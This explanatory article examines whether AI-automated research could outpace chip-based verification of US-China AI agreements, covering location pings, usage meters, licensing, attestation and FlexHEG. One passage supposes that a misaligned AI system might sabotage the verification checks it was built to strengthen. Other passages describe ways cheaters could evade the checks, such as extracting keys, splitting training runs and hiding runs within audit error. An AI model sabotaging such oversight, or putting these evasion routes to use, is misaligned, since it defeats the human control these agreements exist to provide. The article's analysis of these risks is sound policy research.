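# Could automated research outpace hardware-enabled verification of AI agreements?

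## What AI agreements would have to check, and what automated research is

Hardware-enabled verification is a proposed way to check that states keep agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). Verification is how one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is keeping it. Many proposals would build part of this checking into the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to such a chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used.

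Suppose that the United States and China agree to train no model above a certain size, and that each relies on chips of this kind to check the other. Engineers need years to design such chips, and data centres then need more years to replace their legacy chips, meaning those already sold without the feature. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that it would take a few years to develop on-chip checks and install them on enough of the world's hardware. Meanwhile, AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research. If that research makes training much cheaper, or lets developers train in places and ways that the chips' designers did not foresee, the checks could be out of date soon after they are installed.

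The board argues for hardware verification partly because even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Computing power is easier to check. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose kind, needs it, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy data or an algorithm, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

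### Training a model and running it

Developers build a large AI model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text or other data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the model based on how those attempts score. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Reinforcement learning also involves running inference on the chips, because the model must produce its attempts before they can be scored.

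Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. An H100-equivalent is an amount of computing hardware with the same speed as one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

### Three kinds of promise

A cap on training compute is the simplest promise to state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This ceiling is low, since by the paper's figures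 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

To enforce such a cap, a checker must learn whether a group of chips was training models or only running them, and how many operations went into each model. It must also find out whether several small runs, perhaps months apart or in different buildings, added up to one large one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of narrower claims that a checker could test instead: that certain chips do only inference, that the model on them has passed agreed tests, or that training follows declared code and data. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for such tests.

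A limit on the share of computing spent on research requires more checking. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose such a limit for AI companies, and states could adopt the same rule. Each company would log every job its chips run, including the chip-hours, type of work, user and model. In their example, research to make models more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and most of the freed capacity goes to serving customers. In a post of the same name, Larsen and Dean suggest a 15% cap from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway acceleration of AI progress.

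A verifier would need to know the purpose of a computation as well as its size, and chips don't record purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the easiest definition to enforce would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They propose a narrower one that lets companies continue safety research, and they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that matters. Dean and Larsen concede that simple logging would not stop companies determined to cheat, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures.

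The third kind of promise limits where chips may be. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. A checker must then locate each known chip and also find out whether any chips are missing from the list, which is much harder.

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and real training runs might get half of that. At that rate, an unmonitored group with the limit of 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks. Reaching 10^24, where the ban begins, would take about four years, which is too long to be practical. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold, the group could reach in five months a capability that now takes four years.

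All three promises depend on knowing about all the chips. A research share of 15%, for example, means little to a checker who does not know the total. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that almost any limit on research inputs can be evaded by doing the forbidden work on hardware that nobody effectively monitors.

### Algorithmic efficiency and automated research

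Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when researchers find better training methods or better data, and the same compute threshold then permits a more capable model. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement came into effect, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, their ceiling, would be more capable than one trained with that much compute today, potentially much more. Their draft therefore also restricts research.

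Automated research is AI research and development done largely by AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides the skills it requires into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (judging which experiments are worth trying). Models are already strong at the engineering. On taste, IFP cites an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

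The threat automated research poses to an agreement depends on whether research needs large amounts of hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. The draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that amount of hardware without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A secret laboratory could therefore generate ideas with little hardware and still need a big, more visible cluster to learn which ones work. How tightly computing power limits frontier research is not publicly established.

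Automation also changes whom a checker has to watch. Today, perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough to interview. Scher notes that copies of an AI researcher are much harder to detect, especially if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware. But he adds that intrusive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when its targets are AI systems rather than people.

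### Six assumptions behind chip-based checks

Checks built on chips work only if six facts about AI development stay true, and research progress could weaken each of them.

1. Dangerous work needs many chips. A cap on training compute is useless if a handful of chips can produce the forbidden model. Gains in algorithmic efficiency attack this assumption directly.

2. Inspectors and intelligence services can find those chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might miss smaller ones. Records of sales and ownership help, up to a point. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but its search for large facilities located only 15% of the total. Cheaper training makes the search harder, because a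 smaller building will do.

3. The chips that train one model must sit close together. They exchange data constantly, which normally requires very fast links between them. Research on distributed training, which means training one model on chips at several separate sites, would loosen that requirement. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods includes the warning that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to try exactly this.

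4. A checker can recognise what the chips are doing. Large training runs have typical patterns of power draw and network traffic, and verifiers with access to sample workloads can learn to tell them from innocent use. New training methods could change the patterns, particularly if more of the training comes to look like inference.

5. Nobody can make new AI chips in secret. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a hidden factory could not produce frontier AI chips today. Advances in chip design or in manufacturing could change that, and so could cheaper training, since cruder chips from a simpler factory would then be enough.

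6. The safeguards on the chips hold. A chip that vouches for its own location signs its messages with a secret key, and as MIRI notes, current designs would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. AI systems that are good at finding flaws in hardware and software would make such attacks cheaper. Experts already disagree about the starting point: estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board run from two years and tens of millions of dollars for a system ready for production to total impossibility.

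These assumptions can fail together. A large gain in algorithmic efficiency affects the number of chips needed, the search for hidden ones and the secrecy of factories, whereas a new way to extract keys doesn't change the number of chips needed for training. Koopmanschap and Barten examined which controls fail as the required computing power falls, and concluded that the search for hidden chips fails first. They found that monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones hold up better, because an inspector deals with each chip individually, however few a violation takes. If the tracking works, the search has to succeed only once, for the chips that exist when the agreement begins. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which is a significant gap if efficiency keeps improving.

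An agreement can become harder to sustain over time even if research stands still. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers in which the stock of computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project would need less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving the other side less time to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation can be sustained through month 18.9 of the pause. Verified safety research, matched on both sides, extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the example's settings and deserve little weight, but they are of the same order as the few years that the UN board allows for on-chip checks. Gains in algorithmic efficiency would presumably shorten these periods, since a secret project would get further with the same chips.

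### Where diplomacy stands

No agreement with chip-based checks was in force in early December 2026, and the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, were still holding talks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that the two had held a dialogue on AI in September. At the end of the visit, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue, with another exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither step limits anything that a chip could check. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts of the announcement, which nearly match except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China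 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews headlined its report *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they also agreed on basic safety measures, days after the US tightened its limits on chip exports to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific result the day after the meeting, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would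 work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Researchers have gone further than the officials. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, draws on lessons from past cooperation to explore what the two countries could and could not do together to check each other's commitments. The paper, by twelve Chinese and Western authors, also examines how to turn a policy goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, and discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These roughly match the UN board's brief, which distinguishes between audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, and hardware that provides evidence of what it did. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms differ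 in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will require more research and testing, as well as help from public authorities and industry. IFP wants the US government to use the new dialogue for that preparatory work.

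## How chips could report their location, their use and their workloads

A chip could report where it is, how much computing it has done, or which program it has run. Location reports are the closest to everyday use, mainly because of export controls rather than AI agreements. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep evading the rules. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American officials want to know where exported chips end up, so analysts have worked out location checks in considerable detail.

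### Measuring distance with a signed reply

The leading design, ping-based location verification, uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations around the world. A check runs as follows.

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret stored in its hardware, and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
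4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The random number stops the owner from preparing a reply in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied. The delay limits the distance because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If t is the delay and c is the speed of light, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2

The division by two allows for the trip out and back. A delay of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so if the signal went by fibre, the chip is within 1,000 km. It is probably nearer still, since cables bend and network equipment adds delays. A cautious checker would still use the 1,500 km limit, because an owner could build a radio link faster than fibre.

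An owner can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves very little. Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there gets a signed reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km of the server. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. With several landmark servers, the checker can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

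According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and existing chips would need only an update to their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. The article says satellite positioning would not work because a cheat can fake GPS signals, and the signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared several methods and discussed how an owner might attack the delay measurement or the chip's proof of identity. Engineers have since demonstrated the ping on H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

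The ping locates the key rather than the chip, so an ordinary server in Singapore with a copied key would pass every test. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a stored number. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

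The method also works only if the chip replies. If it doesn't, the checker can't tell whether the chip is broken, switched off or hidden, and the owner can keep using a chip that stays silent. Some owners would have legitimate reasons to refuse. The position of a chip on a warship is a military secret, for example, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

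### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, examines location checks as a tool against smuggling. It judges each method by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The methods are physical inspections, video inspections, inspections in which owners mail chips in, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network layout or ping. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

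CSET prefers a central ping system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had earlier estimated that a version using only software would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

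The ping has serious limits even when nobody attacks it. CSET estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is more than the distance between Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. Even this accuracy requires careful timing, because light in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond. The check also can't show who is using a chip, and a customer in one country can rent chips in another over the internet. CSET concludes that location checks would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

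Leads are useful in export enforcement. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. An AI agreement needs much more, because even 1% of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement in about five days, if those 4,500 chips were H100s running at half speed. A check that can't tell neighbouring data centres apart also can't enforce the draft's limit on unmonitored groups of chips, since what look like two small groups might be one larger group. Inspectors would have to visit the site to find out.

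CSET also wants one body to know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, which amounts to a chip registry. An independent operator certified by the US Commerce Department would run the landmark servers, so that no company checks itself. Two rival governments are unlikely to both accept an operator certified by one of them, but each could run its own landmark servers and ping the same chips, since the physics is the same for both. However, a server within 20 miles of a data centre in inland China has to be in China, where the Chinese government could interfere with it. Each side would need to protect its servers in the other's territory, as it would any other inspection equipment.

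### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported chips. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its backers include Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois. Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security purposes, two people with direct knowledge told Reuters.

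The bill has become looser since then. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) that August would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a different text in March 2026. Its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is a mechanism that allows, as far as is practicable, "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Periodic audits at the buyer's site or pings would both qualify. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have a year to impose the requirement.

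Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an owner could remove incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound because, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, owners can already pass audits by showing inspectors dummy servers while the real chips are elsewhere.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review, in a story published on 12 November, that when technical safeguards came up in private discussion, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that, by Foster's account, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that the company did not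 respond to the magazine's requests to confirm the story. In October Nvidia had told the magazine that governments and media had found only insignificant diversion of its products, "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power.

Other critics worry about privacy. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that pings would reveal only a chip's approximate region and nothing about the models or data on it. That is reassuring for owners, but it also means that location checks alone can't enforce a rule about training.

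Nvidia's actions soon gave Foster's account some support. On 30 November, as Congress prepared to question the company about reports that its most advanced chips had reached China, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that its records feed Commerce Department audits. The tool estimates location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, or about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Voltgrid News found that the announcement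 included neither a start date for the rule nor any consequences for companies that refuse.

The largest chip designer requires a location check from its customers, so it is hard to keep calling such checks infeasible. However, nobody has shown how the tool performs in the most important case, against a government that wants to fake a location.

The bill had not become law by the end of November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill in December. Even if it passes, the act would only partly meet the needs of an agreement. It covers American chips abroad, so China would learn nothing about the chips inside the United States, and neither side would learn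 about chips that Chinese companies design. Chinese officials are also suspicious of chip tracking. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after US lawmakers had called for tracking features.

### Counting operations and licensing them

A usage meter keeps a running total of a chip's work, stored in memory that the owner cannot reset. The chip signs the total before sending it to the checker. Data-centre operators already collect figures on each chip's power use and temperature, but they control the software that gathers those figures, and an agreement needs a count that they cannot alter.

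The total number of operations limits what a group of chips could have trained. At half speed, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^21 operations in a month. A hundred of them perform 1.3 × 10^23, so a checker with trustworthy meters knows that they did not train a model with 10^24 operations that month. Ten thousand H100s perform 1.3 × 10^25, which could have gone into answering customers' questions or into training a model with thirteen times the 10^24 limit. The meters would show the same total in both cases, so the checker would also need evidence about the work itself.

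Counting a chip's operations requires choosing how to weight them by precision. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, so a meter that treats the two alike will give odd results. The right weighting depends on how well developers can train with low-precision numbers, which is a research question whose answer changes over time.

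Offline licensing adds a penalty, because a chip stops working if its licence runs out before a new one arrives. A licence is a signed message from a regulator that permits one particular chip to perform a set number of operations. The chip checks the signature and counts down the operations as it works. Each licence has a serial number so that the owner can't use it twice. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can bring the licence on a memory stick. An H100 running at half speed would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in about 23 days.

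Under offline licensing, a chip soon stops working if its owner avoids the regulator, whereas ignoring a ping leaves the chip working. Kulp and colleagues (2024), in a RAND report titled *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, analysed offline licensing as a way to support export controls, alongside a separate device that would limit data links between chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*, argued that a firmware update could bring a basic version to existing chips within a year if they have certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. He acknowledged that this version would be vulnerable to physical attacks without new hardware.

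Offline licensing is still a proposal, but Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, checked before the chip could connect. In an agreement between rivals, the difficulty is deciding who signs the licences. If Washington alone signed them, it could shut down Chinese data centres by not issuing new ones, and if both governments had to sign, each could shut down the other's data centres. A government might accept that risk for a small class of very large machines, but it is hard to imagine one accepting it for the computers that run its hospitals and banks.

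Gains in algorithmic efficiency would let an owner train the same model with fewer licences. The regulator could respond by issuing smaller licences, with no change to the hardware. But the regulator would first have to learn of the improvement, which might be a competitor's secret. Smaller licences would also restrict everyone who runs AI for ordinary purposes.

### Showing which program ran

Workload attestation gives the checker signed evidence of what a chip ran. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect or change. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short string of digits that changes if even one character of the program does. The hardware signs the hash with its private key, and the checker can then compare it remotely with the hash of the program they expected.

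Companies already sell chips that can produce signed reports. Nvidia introduced this feature for AI chips with the H100, mainly so that customers could process private data on rented machines without trusting the cloud company. Fleet Intelligence also relies on signed reports from the chip. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the tool supports them only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which are newer than the H100. Such a scheme would leave out a great many older chips.

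Checking a workload is harder for an inspector than for a cloud customer, who wrote the program and knows which one should be running. The inspector gets only a hash, so someone has to read the code to find out what the program does, or both sides have to agree on a list of permitted programs. Both options are difficult because AI companies change their training code constantly and guard it closely. Many programs can also train a tiny model or a huge one, depending on the settings and data, so the signed evidence would have to include both.

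Attestation works best for narrow claims about stable software, such as those Amodo lists. A company that serves the same approved model on the same program for months can prove it fairly easily. Proving that no chip in a research laboratory did anything forbidden is much harder, because attestation covers only the work that the owner submits, and signed reports of permitted work on some chips are not evidence about what other chips did.

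### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors could close that gap by asking the owner to account for all of the hardware's time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The owner would keep a log like the one Dean and Larsen propose. The declared jobs, repairs and idle time should add up to the total, and the owner would have to explain any shortfall.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 556,000 chip-hours on H100s at half speed, or 7.7% of this data centre's monthly total. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect of auditors would allow nearly 8 × 10^23 operations to go undetected each month, so a company could exceed the ceiling in two months while staying within the margin of error. That error may be acceptable for a limit on research's share of computing, but it is far too large for a cap on single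 training runs as low as MIRI's.

The checker must also find out whether the declarations are true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes three measures for doing this. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how the run produced those weights. Inspectors would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

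An inspector picks some snapshots and asks the developer to match each one to a declared run. The developer supplies the code, the data and two saved copies of the model, one from shortly before the snapshot and one from shortly after. The inspector then repeats that stretch of training from the earlier copy and compares the result with the later one. The two won't match exactly, because chips round numbers and the order of additions can vary, so both sides have to agree in advance on how much difference to allow. They would repeat the training in a data centre they both trust, where the inspector can see the result without taking away the developer's secrets.

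Sampling limits the inspector's work. If a hidden run uses a fraction p of the chip-hours and the inspector checks n random moments, the chance that every check misses the run is (1 − p)^n. For the run of 10^24 operations above, p is 7.7%, and 38 checks give a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same model tenfold, p falls to 0.77% and the inspector needs about 390 checks. The work grows in proportion to the gain in efficiency, which an inspectorate could manage for a while, particularly if AI systems did the re-running. However, even when a check hits the hidden run, the developer may have a false but convincing explanation ready.

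*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines methods like these so that no single one has to be perfect. It describes six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A monitoring device on the network cable could record hashes of the data that enters and leaves a server. The checker could later compare these hashes with re-run work. Such devices would also work with older chips, since the chips need no special features. Each side could build its own devices and let the other take them apart. The approach has only reached pilots like Amodo's and is still far from use across a whole data centre.

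### A processor that enforces rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues, 2025) describes a design, called FlexHEG, that would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would monitor the chip and check its activity against rules that both sides have agreed on. A sealed enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. The design would be open so that either government could examine it for hidden features.

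The processor could also enforce rules, such as allowing a chip to run only models that have passed agreed safety tests, or stopping a training run when it reaches the ceiling. The owner's code and data would stay inside the enclosure, and outsiders would learn only that the chip had followed the rules. In a companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne compare versions that range from firmware changes to specially built hardware. They focus on an "interlock", in which the secure processor has direct access to the paths that carry data to the AI chip.

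FlexHEG is the best suited of these mechanisms to a field that keeps changing, because the parties can update the rules without replacing the chips. If training came to need a tenth as much compute, they could lower the ceiling in software. But they would have to agree on the change, and a government that had just gained from a new training method would have a strong reason to delay. An update also can't add capabilities the hardware lacks. For example, it couldn't make the chips recognise a new kind of training if that required data that never passes through the secure processor.

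Petrie and Aarne thought in 2025 that such mechanisms could be in use by 2027. That looks optimistic for anything beyond firmware. FlexHEG is still a proposal, and it would require the most from chip makers. Its value also depends on whether its enclosure can resist tampering by a state that has the chip and plenty of time.

### What research could change

Location checks rely on the speed of light and the chip's key, so they work however developers train models, although a better algorithm makes each missing chip matter more. Metering is more vulnerable to algorithmic progress, because the count of operations stays correct while developers get more capability from each one. Attestation and re-running depend on recognising the work, so a new training method can undermine them even if it saves no compute. Every mechanism also needs hardware that resists attack.

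| Mechanism | State in late 2026 | Fact it relies on | Research that could change that fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location check | Nvidia's tool in use on over 100,000 chips; pings demonstrated on H100s | No signal outruns light, and only the chip holds its key | Ways to extract or copy keys |
| Usage metering | Operators' own readings in use; tamper-proof counts proposed | A given number of operations buys a roughly known capability | More efficient training; training with low-precision numbers |
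| Offline licensing | Proposal, with a published firmware design | As for metering, and the chip really stops when its licence runs out | More efficient training; ways to bypass firmware |
| Trusted execution environment | On sale, for cloud customers' privacy | Someone can tell what the signed program does | Training methods that resemble permitted work; attacks on the protected area |
| Chip-hour accounting and re-running | Pilots | All the chips are on the list, forbidden runs take a noticeable share of their time, and repeated work gives nearly the same result | Cheaper training; training spread over undeclared sites; methods that are hard to repeat exactly |
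| FlexHEG | Proposal | The secure processor sees enough to apply the rule, and the enclosure holds | Workloads split so that no one processor sees the whole; physical attacks |

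## Three views on whether such checks would last

Researchers who have studied these checks agree that progress in AI could weaken them, but they draw different conclusions. Some expect research to overtake any check that engineers design today. Others think the rules will have to change often, but that chips and chip factories will remain the best place to enforce them. A third group thinks chip checks can gain time, but only if states also restrict AI research. Most of this work dates from 2024 and 2025, when automated research was still largely a prediction.

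### First view: research would outrun the checks

The fullest version of this argument is in an appendix to an otherwise hopeful report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements if they had the political will, and that on-site inspectors could often make up for missing technology. The appendix considers whether highly capable AI would make the mechanisms useless, and its argument is roughly as follows.

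1. Engineers are designing the mechanisms against today's threats, in a world without very powerful AI.
2. Many of the mechanisms depend on hardware, which is slow to replace.
3. AI systems may come to contribute so much to science, including AI research, that decades of progress happen in months.
4. Such progress could give a cheating state much stronger attacks and new ways to make advanced chips.

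Therefore the mechanisms would probably fail once such AI exists, and states would need new ones.

For the fourth premise, Scher and Thiergart start from the definition of the most capable attackers in Nevo and colleagues' work on data-centre security, which describes an operation by about 1,000 people over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Very few organisations can mount one today. With AI systems as good as human experts, many more could, and a top-priority state operation might resemble 100,000 experts working at once. A sealed enclosure that withstands the first kind of attack might not survive the second. Scher and Thiergart add that quantum computers, or whatever follows them, might break cryptographic methods that people trust today.

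The argument also relies on training algorithms changing much faster than hardware. A developer can use a better algorithm in the next training run, and finding such algorithms is intellectual work that AI might automate early. For hardware, Scher and Thiergart estimate, for example, that inference-only chips would take at least two years to develop and test, and longer to make up a large share of the world's computing.

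The premises require different levels of AI, however. Stronger attacks require only large numbers of AI systems about as good as human experts. The appendix's argument about new ways of making chips assumes superintelligent systems, and its claim that designing robust mechanisms now is probably futile applies only to a world with superintelligence. The argument is therefore much stronger against tamper-proofing than against monitoring factories. It also concerns only what is plausible and includes no estimate of when any particular mechanism would fail.

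Verifiers could use AI too. Scher and Thiergart accept that states could update some mechanisms and that AI systems could help strengthen them. But this helps least with hardware already deployed, and it assumes that the AI systems are trustworthy. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might sabotage the checks it was supposed to improve.

Waiting makes the problem worse, because if governments act only once AI systems match human experts at many tasks, the checks will have to start under the conditions they are least suited to. Scher and Thiergart admit that a runaway acceleration of research may seem remote, but they point out that an ambitious international agreement seems remote too.

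Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reached a similar conclusion about compute thresholds in autumn 2024, without assuming automated research. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argued that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, so governments have to keep raising it to spare small firms. But raising it exempts increasingly capable models, because developers also learn to reach a given capability with less computing. Ball gave the example of GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key tests.

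Ball thought that distributed training could make thresholds useless. A developer could split a run of 10^26 FLOP among several data centres and stay below the limit at each one. He expected progress because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it. Large companies want to combine their sites, universities want to pool their chips, and Chinese developers want to get around export controls. But he cautioned that nobody knew how many sites a run could use, how far apart they could be, or whether different types of chip could work together.

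His essay was part of a debate about domestic law that has since moved on. Its main targets were SB 1047, a California bill that had just been vetoed, and proposed rules that would have made data centres check the identity of large customers. Splitting a run defeats such rules because each data centre's operator sees only its own share. Splitting would be less effective against an agreement with a full chip registry and accounts for every chip-hour. A checker who saw four runs of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP could add them up to 10^26, but would have to recognise that they belonged together. A cheat could also use chips missing from the registry.

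### Second view: chips and factories are the lasting anchor

Supporters of the second view accept much of this. They think it shows that particular thresholds won't last, but they still regard hardware as the best place to enforce whatever rules replace them. No single work makes the whole argument, though the main works together support these steps.

1. The most capable AI needs a great deal of computing power.
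2. Computing power is easier to detect, withhold and measure than anything else that goes into AI, and few firms make the chips.
3. States can change the rules that chips enforce without replacing the chips.
4. When research changes what is dangerous, states can therefore change the rules and keep the hardware, the registry and the monitoring of factories.

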